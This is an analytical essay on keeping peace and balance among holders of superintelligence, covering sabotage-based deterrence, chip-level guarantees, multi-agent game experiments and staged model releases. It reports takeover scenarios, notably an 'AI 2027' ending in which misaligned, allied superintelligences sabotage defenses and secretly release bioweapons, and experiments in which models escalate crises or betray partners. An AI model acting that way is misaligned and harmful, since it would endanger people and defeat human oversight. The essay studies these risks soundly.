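Rival firms under the same working government may coexist peacefully even if rival governments can't, because courts can enforce the firms' contracts. This peace lasts only while the government is stronger than the firms.

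**Indivisible stakes** are Fearon's third reason, and the one he finds least convincing. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but they could draw lots for it or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, since a prince who lost the draw might fight anyway. Rivals racing to superintelligence could share access and profits if they trusted one another to keep the agreement, even though being first can look like an indivisible prize. Clever advisers should be good at designing such bargains but not at enforcing them.

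### More holders, weaker deterrence

With *n* holders, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs have to stay at peace. The table shows how this and two other problems grow with *n*, assuming each pair has a 0.1% chance of war per year, each holder independently has a 95% chance of showing restraint, and the victim of an anonymous attack can only guess who did it.

| Holders | Pairs | Yearly chance that at least one pair fights | Chance that all the others show restraint | Chance of guessing the attacker |
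|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.4% | 63% | 11% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% | 0.6% | 1% |

The third column is probably too pessimistic. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and in any year nearly all of them are at peace, because most have no serious quarrel or can't easily reach each other. Cyberattacks make distance matter less, but they don't create quarrels. A potential aggressor must also consider that others may join the victim, which is how a balance of power is supposed to work.

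Rivals may be willing to hold back only if everyone else does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument by Katzke, Futerman and Young that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side races if it expects the other to but prefers mutual restraint, in this case because a race could end in war or loss of control. This is encouraging for two rivals who can watch each other, but less so for a hundred, because distrust of one holder can lead all the others to race.

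Retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. If an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation, the threat of retaliation deters the attack only if the victim has more than a 20% chance of identifying the attacker. With two holders, there is only one suspect. With ten, there are nine suspects, so a random guess is right 11% of the time, which is too low to deter the attack. A wrong guess also punishes someone innocent. Superintelligent investigators would do better than guessing, though attackers could use their own superintelligence to leave false clues.

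Accidents also become more likely as more holders automate their defenses. In 2003 an American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it, as Hammond and colleagues recount. In 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could follow. An exchange can halt trading, but two automated armies have no higher authority to stop them.

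The last problem is the reward for moving first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence. Suppose a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability *π*, and the attacker loses *D* if it fails. Ignoring any losses from the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*. If *π* is 10% and *D* is 1,000, victory has to be worth at least 9,000. Missiles that survive an attack keep *π* low, so both sides can wait. In the paper's AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate and waiting isn't safe.

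That conclusion depends on one holder being able to pull far ahead. If rivals stay within a few months of each other and a lead that short doesn't matter much, nobody gains much by striking before the next advance. Keeping capabilities close together could therefore make war less likely, which is a point in favor of sharing them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The great powers have avoided nuclear war for eight decades, which makes it seem plausible that holders of superintelligence would deter one another too. But Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence relies on conditions that AI lacks or may lack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows where it came from. Enough weapons survive a first strike to strike back, and almost nothing can stop them. The weapons don't launch themselves,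 and both sides understand all of this.

AI progress comes in small steps, often with no visible change to the building where it happens, and a sufficiently capable system might act on its own. Also, only nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, so even a perfect record of deterrence among them would be weak evidence about a hundred holders of superintelligence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

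Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. It works as follows:

1. A state sees a rival approaching superintelligence that the rival alone would control, or might lose control of.
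2. The state fears this outcome more than it fears the consequences of sabotage.
3. It starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombs data centers.
4. The rival expects all this and decides not to make a bid for dominance, or agrees to negotiate.

Under the proposal, states would try to prevent accidental escalation by discussing which projects would provoke them, agreeing on graduated responses and letting others verify what they are doing. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals couldn't disrupt them.

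MAIM resembles a conditional ban more than wide distribution, because it keeps the balance by stopping anyone from getting superintelligence alone. But a commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the gap between rivals matters, not how capable they are. If the gap stays small, there is less reason to attack. The commenter counts stealing a rival's model as a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap. On this reading, several states could build superintelligence together, as long as none rushed ahead.

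Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This reply is reasonable for sudden, dramatic acts but weaker for AI research, where people have been handing one task after another to AI. Anthropic's progress had already sped up considerably by October 2026 with people still in charge, and it's hard to say which further step would count as full autonomy.

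Even a clear line helps only if others can see a country cross it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years. They also say, correctly, that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, but MAIM still needs visibility to work.

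Sabotage may also be a weak punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue that a country that stops voluntarily loses its program, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. MAIM could therefore delay a program even where it failed to deter it.

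The threat also has to be believable. In 2018 the United States announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments see a solo bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is wary of the whole discussion and sees a lot of hype in it, especially among technologists.

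The balance might not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than racing but warns that AI-assisted surveillance and stronger security could make covert sabotage impossible. If only missile strikes could still stop a project, every dispute would start at a high level of escalation.

MAIM is most plausible for two or three great powers that know one another well. If ten powers could each sabotage the others, and each mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one once every fifty years, there would be a mistaken attack every five years on average. The victim might not know who did it.

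### Guarantees built into chips

Rivals might have less reason to attack if their hardware could enforce agreements between them, which would address Fearon's commitment problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips. It could let outsiders verify what a chip had been doing, or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. States could change the rules only if all or most of the participants signed the update. A country could still leave the agreement by making chips without the processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

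Some of the guarantees would preserve the balance of power. States could limit the computing power that goes into a model, require its developer to share access, or give each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie call the last option a less explosive version of MAIM. A lagging country wouldn't have to disable anything, because the threat would help it negotiate access or a slower pace. Limits on computing power, however, wouldn't stop a country from pulling ahead with better algorithms.

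Other guarantees would protect sovereignty. The leader could keep its lead but promise to leave other countries' nuclear deterrents intact, or to train its military drones to refuse offensive missions. Leaders would much prefer this to giving up their lead. Followers should be wary, because they may be too weak to renegotiate by the time somebody invents an unforeseen weapon.

All of this depends on chips that mutually suspicious governments can trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each bloc make its own security processor and requiring both processors to agree before a chip runs. They would also have inspectors take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these inspections would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If one state secretly found a flaw, the system would be worse than none, because that state could escape the rules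 while everyone else stayed bound.

The proposal is better at keeping peace among states than at giving power to their citizens. If a few governments can jointly switch off most of the world's AI hardware, they are close to being a monopoly themselves, and the public's main protection would be that those governments distrust one another.

### What interacting AI agents have done

Researchers have started to test how AI agents treat one another. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent could take more for itself, but if they all took too much, the resource collapsed. Researchers tested 15 models, and even the best prevented a collapse in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, even when they started from neutral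 conditions and had peaceful options.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side of the road. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary models. Zuckerberg wants agents with many different values, and they would need shared conventions for situations like this.

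Newer models have not been reliably more peaceful. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and believable threats on both sides sped up the conflict. No model backed down completely, even under acute pressure. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. These results count against expecting deterrence to work among AI advisers, because deterrence requires a believable threat to make the other side stop.

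How much agents cooperate depends heavily on who trained them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8%, and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds, then betrayed its partner in the tenth. If cooperative agents do worse against ruthless ones, competition could push users toward ruthless agents.

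Greater reasoning ability doesn't necessarily help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in games with a shared resource. Several had near-perfect scores on questions about managing it but did worse at making it last.

*CoopEval* (2026) reports the most hopeful result. Its models always betrayed one another in plain social dilemmas, but some arrangements designed to reward cooperation worked much better than others. Under these arrangements, selection for successful strategies increased cooperation. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were often self-interested. So institutions may matter more than good character, which is also the usual finding about people.

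These games undermine the assumption that capable, obedient agents will find peaceful bargains by default. They are not reliable forecasts, though, because the models had no real country to lose and small changes in instructions can change how they play.

### Threats between agents

Dickens worries that many superintelligent agents with different goals could cause enormous suffering through war, revenge and blackmail. An agent might threaten to torture someone unless another agent gave in, and then carry out the threat.

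Human blackmailers often have no reason to carry out a threat once the victim has refused. A kidnapper who gets no ransom gains nothing by killing the hostage, so the family may doubt the threat. A machine that can't back down from its threat removes that doubt. This makes the family more likely to pay, but if they refuse, the hostage dies. The victim's side can bind itself in the same way never to pay. If both sides commit before either learns what the other has done, the threat is carried out although nobody benefits. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which could lead to a "commitment race".

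The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. Often called Dead Hand, it was supposed to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. It made retaliation more believable but harder to stop after a mistake.

One possible remedy is for rivals to agree in advance that their agents will bargain as before but replace the worst threats with milder ones, so that a failed negotiation leads to financial losses instead of deaths. It is difficult, however, to make the milder threats influence the bargaining as much as the original ones would. Agents built on the same model might also show restraint because each expects the other to reason in the same way. If so, having only a few underlying models could help keep the peace, though it also makes shared errors more likely.

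Blackmail is already a crime, so police and AI agents that follow the law could prevent much of it among citizens. States have no such protection from one another. A monopolist would have no rival superintelligences to threaten, but it could still threaten everyone else.

### Losing influence without a war

Holders of superintelligence could avoid every war and still lose control of their future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about rulers who no longer need human labor to economies and cultures. As AI takes over people's roles, economies and cultures can keep growing while serving people less, even if no AI rebels or seizes power.

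Competition pushes owners to hand decisions to AI. An economy could start as two equal halves, one where people approve every important decision and output grows by 5% a year, and one where AI decides and output grows by 10%. After thirty years the first half would be only 20% of the total, and after sixty about 6%. This would happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, and each owner who handed over more decisions would have a good reason to.

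Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to voters, and those firms can outspend their human critics on lobbying. If the government tries to slow automation, a rival state that doesn't may overtake it.

People with superintelligent advisers would probably foresee this, but foresight wouldn't be enough to prevent it. An adviser can warn a factory owner that society is automating too fast and still recommend automating the factory, because an owner who stopped alone would only go bankrupt. The advisers would have to help people make and enforce a collective agreement. They might be very good at that, and democracies have managed to ban profitable practices such as child labor.

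A better reply is that people can have influence without working. Retired shareholders can still vote to replace a company's directors, and a loyal superintelligence could watch those directors more closely than any shareholder can today. If most people owned a meaningful share of the automated economy, they could keep both their income and some control. But wide access to AI doesn't give people those shares, and owners depend on a government to protect their property. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labor or taxes might stop protecting it.

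Some delegation is harmless. People let doctors and pilots make decisions for them without losing control of their lives, because they can choose someone else. Delegation becomes dangerous when anyone who took a decision back alone would lose too much by doing so. A monopolist could avoid the pressure to keep up with rivals, since it would have none, but everyone else would have lost their influence from the start.

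## Can release be staged so that defenders are ready first?

A developer can let defenders use a new model first and release it widely once they have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. Everyone still gets the capability, but attackers get it later. Several versions of wide distribution rely on this staging, and AI companies began to practice it in 2026.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, shares the fear that AI will help terrorists hack power grids or make pathogens. But she rejects a common remedy, nonproliferation, which means limiting a dangerous capability to those who already have it.

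Toner's main reason is that it keeps getting cheaper to reach a given level of performance. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $770,000 in four years, even if chips get no cheaper. A government can watch the few companies able to spend a billion dollars, but it would need far more intrusive powers to watch everyone who can spend a million. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

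She calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the work doesn't involve AI, such as training staff at power companies, screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged such preparation alongside restrictions on the models.

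Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing a dangerous capability, which she supports as long as nobody expects the delay to last forever. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that defenders start sooner. In 2025, she thought the forecast was already clear enough to begin preparing for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

### A short repair and a long one

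Staging works only if defenders can build and install a defense between the first warning that a capability is coming and the point when cheap copies of it exist.

A buffer can be long enough to write a patch but much too short to install it widely. Suppose there is no warning and the lag is 93 days, as it was for the best open-weight model in December 2026. A repair that took 71 days, as the PHP one did, would leave 22 days for installation. At the installation pace assumed earlier, with half of all servers never patched, about 80% of servers would still be vulnerable when the copies arrived. With a ten-month lag, just over 50% would be.

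A vaccine that takes eleven months to develop would be about eight months late if the lag is 93 days, and a month late if the lag is ten months, not counting the time to distribute it. Biological defenses can be ready in time only if people start work on them before the capability appears. If fitting air filters in most public buildings took five years and the lag were ten months, the work would have to begin more than four years before the capability appears.

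The relevant lag also depends on who is attacking. A criminal group might rent enough hardware to run a large open-weight model as soon as somebody publishes it, while a poorer attacker may have to wait until a similar model runs on a laptop. Toner says that wait is often only a couple of years.

Toner admits that her approach could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats could also arrive together. That is likely under recursive self-improvement, when one buffer might have to cover a decade's worth of dangerous discoveries.

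### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to start building defenses long before a buffer opens. He introduced his program, d/acc, in an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic.

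The program would speed up four kinds of technology:

- **Physical defense and resilience**, such as independent solar power for each village, so that people can survive when supply chains break.
- **Biological defense**, such as cleaner indoor air, sewage monitoring and vaccines that any modern medical facility can make.
- **Computer security**, such as code that programmers can mathematically prove correct, and software that isolates a break-in.
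- **Defense against deception**, such as apps that spot scams and systems that let users with different views add corrections to misleading posts.

Buterin wants these defenses decentralized partly because he thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its independence and liberal government. This example is suggestive at most, since many mountainous countries have had warlords or dictators.

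His other reason is stronger. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues that the danger often comes from the center. Governments paid for risky virus research that he says may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. A country that relies on one central defense is also in trouble if somebody captures or hacks that defense.

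Buterin has changed his program since 2023. Critics in AI safety told him that his defenses might take half a century to build, while superintelligence could be six years away. He found this the most compelling objection and added two ways to slow AI down. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe, which would give a power company a strong reason to secure its network.

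If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures each week from three major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Buterin calls both liability and the chip scheme temporary stopgaps, because he expects whatever a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. The chip scheme is a large concession from someone who distrusts central power, since the three bodies could together stop almost all advanced AI.

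More recently, Buterin has talked about "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

The program's practical weakness is that good defenses don't get built just because they are possible. In the 2024 interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin complained that many protections against disease weren't being put in place, even though they would require no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money.

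### The exchange over "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker gains godlike tools while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are today. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

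He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, instant testing 3-fold and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together they would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). In the 2024 interview he imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. The three defenses would bring that down to one, so the outbreak would stop growing.

But this assumes that everybody has all three defenses. If each reached a random half of the population, together they would cut transmission only about 2.9-fold, and each infected person would still infect about six others.

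Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the story could build the defenses, because all the superintelligences are misaligned and would sabotage any project that threatened their plans. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, adds in the same discussion that the best AIs are all allied. These are good answers about the scenario, but they depend on alignment having failed. If superintelligences obey their users, a city can order its own superintelligence to design air filters, and Buterin's argument becomes much stronger.

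Kokotajlo's other reply applies even if alignment works. He expects power to become too concentrated, and thinks defenders six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks six months would matter little, because taking over the world and installing physical defenses would both take years. Davidson is probably right if the attacker needs factories, but six months would probably matter if the attacker could win in an afternoon through a computer network.

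Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that defenses come first in practice. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that opposing open-source AI becomes riskier if defense is feasible, and he also rejects the assumption that one dominant, aligned AI is the only way forward. He disagrees with Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over pursuing attackers, because sometimes no adequate protection exists. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

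Buterin concedes that his biological defenses don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues that they only need to make it likely that an attack will partly fail, because that risk would deter a powerful AI with a lot to lose. It wouldn't deter a terrorist who would be satisfied with killing a million people instead of a billion. So his defenses would have to work better against human attackers whose AI systems obey them than against the AI in the scenario.

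### Restricted release in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

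About 50 organizations got access at first. Within a month or so, they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the program had reached well under 1% of them.

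The head start over the public lasted nine weeks. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to end a head start early, though the timing doesn't prove that money drove this decision.

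The public versions have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the restricted model and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying system. Only vetted security teams and life scientists could use it as Mythos, and by default they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The temporary delay has become a lasting division between kinds of users. The public product already contains the capability, so the public's safety now depends on the safeguards working.

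OpenAI has released models in a similar way. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to institutions that passed a review.

### What defenders fixed

Progress on repairs has been much slower than on discovery, at least in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
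| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from Anthropic's online dashboard as Openwall (2026) quoted it, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). At the average pace between those dates, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if nobody reported any more.

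This probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, many reports were recent, and about 3,200 of those in the November total were sent without an independent check, so some may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says the company removed duplicates from the November count, so the counts for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable. On the other hand, a flaw counts as patched as soon as the maintainer publishes the repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

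In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average can't include most of the hard cases. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Firms using a public Claude model to repair their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These firms employ both the people who find a flaw and the people who can fix it.

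The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders need to judge its results. Anthropic's reason was that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has since posted a digital fingerprint of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the published details against the original. These fingerprints partly address Schneier's complaint, but they don't cover most of what the partners found in their own software.

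Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months of June. CEPS (2026), a European research institute, notes that one company's restraint works only until open models catch up, because people can then run equally capable models without guardrails. The program has given some large organizations a valuable head start, but on the evidence so far, volunteers won't have fixed most of the reported flaws in open-source software by then.

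### Who was left out

When a company gives some users a model first, it also decides who has to wait. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the European Union to demand access to Mythos. According to The Next Web, it argued that European banks couldn't realistically test their defenses without the model. The Next Web also reported that, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which became the first EU institution in the program. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks still hadn't worked out access. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes his warning that banks are too interconnected for each country to have its own approach.

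Competition helped a little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that while Anthropic was under pressure, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model and began contacting EU member states.

Governments can also cut off staged access. After the June release, the US government used export controls to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval, and the government has since lifted the controls. A foreign hospital that had built its security around the model would have lost it. Staged access shares this weakness with other hosted access, and the defenders who depend on it most have little say in the decision.

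### Early copies for governments

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg proposes a form of staging that wouldn't make the public wait. Laboratories would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. The government could then start repairing critical systems while the laboratory finishes the model. He allows that taking more time might sometimes be safer when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, but he opposes a fixed review period.

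The proposal uses time that would otherwise be wasted, but that time may be short. If training takes four months and the model becomes useful for finding flaws halfway through, defenders get two months, less than the PHP repair took. An unfinished model may also miss flaws that the finished one can find. Much of the software that governments rely on belongs to someone else, as PHP does, so officials could find a flaw but be unable to repair it themselves.

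It would also give one government a regular advantage over its citizens and other countries, since officials would have each model before anyone could check how they were using it. Zuckerberg presents the exchange as a way to strengthen national security without upsetting the balance of power. That would be easier to believe if independent inspectors could confirm that officials used the checkpoints to repair systems and not to break into them. Requiring laboratories to hand over checkpoints would also make it harder for them to train a powerful model in secret and keep it. Zuckerberg doesn't mention this benefit, though he considers that scenario the most dangerous.

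### Dickens's small steps

Dickens would stage the capability itself, so that no laboratory ever has a decisive advantage to hoard:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better one, too small an advance to defeat all the earlier systems combined.
3. Give everyone the better one, and repeat.

If the leading developer keeps a new generation of AI for itself, it risks a conflict with the rest of the world that it can't win. Dickens estimates a 1–10% chance that this risk would prevent a developer from refusing to share. He offers no calculation, and he would much prefer to pause AI development. He also doubts that the plan helps if attacking is easier than defending.

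Each step in a staged release has to be small enough that the developer can't overtake everyone else. Under the overtaking condition in the discussion of computing power, a developer with 20% of the world's hardware can outweigh everyone else once its systems are more than four times as efficient as theirs. If each generation is three times as efficient as the last, a developer that withholds one generation has 0.6 units of effective computing power against 0.8 for the others, so it loses. If it secretly uses that generation to build another, it has 1.8 units and wins. The others have to discover that it withheld the first generation before the second is ready.

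Defenders also have to resist together. If those who join in hold only a quarter of the remaining hardware, no step is small enough to keep them ahead, because a developer with 20% of the total can already match them. The plan therefore needs fairly equal shares of hardware from the start, as well as an enforceable agreement to keep progress slow.

Small steps would still help defenders in a way Dickens doesn't claim, because each generation would expose a limited set of new flaws, and developers could wait for repairs before building the next. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would take seven threefold steps. At six months per step, that would take three and a half years, which is probably enough for most software repairs but not for defenses that take decades.

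### How long should the head start last?

Staging is most useful when defenders can use the new model to find weaknesses and repair them before attackers get access. Firefox is a good example because Mozilla controls the code and can send repairs directly to its users. If there is no defense against a weapon, a delay only postpones the first attack, though it still helps if people use the time to invent a defense or restrict the materials.

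A longer buffer is also dangerous because it gives whoever holds the model a longer head start. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with 20% of the hardware gains the fourfold advantage it needs to match everyone else combined in about nine months. A repair like PHP's would be finished by then, but a vaccine that takes eleven months would not, and the developer could be stronger than everyone else combined by the time it was ready. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would catch up in less than five months.

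This limit applies to a developer's lead over its rivals, which may be much shorter than its lead over the public. If several laboratories reached the same level within weeks, they could all withhold a dangerous capability for a year without any one pulling far ahead of the others. The public would then depend on the laboratories not joining forces.

Staged release would also depend on developers finishing the process. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting for defenders or has decided to keep its best model for itself. Developers could make this clearer by announcing in advance what would trigger each stage, such as a date or a share of serious flaws patched, and letting outsiders check whether each condition had been met.

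## Does spreading superintelligence remove the need for a ban or a monopoly?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't stop one holder from pulling ahead later, and preventing that could take many of the controls that a ban would need. Wide distribution appeals partly because it seems to need no central authority. A developer can publish the weights and leave courts, markets and rival owners to deal with the consequences.

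Dickens raises this problem with his own plan for sharing AI in small steps. The plan works only if AI advances slowly everywhere, so somebody has to enforce the pace. He thinks enforcement would require a binding international agreement, a rule against recursive self-improvement, chip monitoring, and something like a remote kill switch on every data center in case one party broke the rules. A pause would need much the same measures, and he considers it safer, so he doesn't see what advantage the plan would have.

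### Policing a balance and policing a ban

In one way, a balance would be harder to police than a ban, under which any very large training run is a violation. Because a balance allows large runs, inspectors would have to find out whether a laboratory has discovered a better method and kept it secret, or has held back a new model for its own use. They would need access to the secrets laboratories guard most closely, which Anthropic was unwilling to let METR publish.

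In another way, a balance would be easier to police. It only has to stop a project that could overpower everyone else, while a ban has to stop every project that could build superintelligence, however few chips that takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. A project that hid 100,000 of them, about 0.5%, would have to use them roughly 200 times as efficiently as everyone else to outweigh the rest. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is a lead of about three years.

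A secret project would have to get three years ahead of rivals who were also improving if there were a balance of power. Under a ban, everyone else would have stopped, so the project would only have to make three years' worth of progress without being noticed. This is a serious weakness of a ban if alignment works, because a project that cheated successfully would have a monopoly.

A balance loses its advantage against weapons. A group that runs an obedient superintelligence on 100 hidden chips can't conquer anyone, but it might design a pathogen, even if its neighbors have better systems. Supporters of wide distribution then have to control the materials needed to make one, or search for small groups of chips just as the enforcers of a ban would. So Dickens is right that a balance needs heavy enforcement if a small lead can grow quickly or if small groups can do great harm. If neither is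 true, wide distribution could work with much less enforcement.

### The case for prohibition

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for a ban even if engineers solve alignment, because obedient systems could still concentrate power in a few companies, spread the ability to make weapons, and frighten governments into war. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality, and superhuman intelligence, but allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. Examples include a system that designs proteins brilliantly but can do nothing else, and a general assistant that needs constant supervision.

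This is a strong challenge to wide distribution because it casts doubt on the size of the gains. Aguirre thinks such tools can transform medicine, science and education. If they can deliver most of what people want, then giving everyone superintelligence adds a large risk for a modest extra benefit.

Tools might not be enough, though. Much of the hoped-for benefit comes from millions of AIs doing research without a person checking each step. If supervised tools took ten years longer to cure a disease, many patients would die waiting. It is also hard to keep tools from becoming agents, because a user can turn a capable general assistant into one by letting it carry out its own plans.

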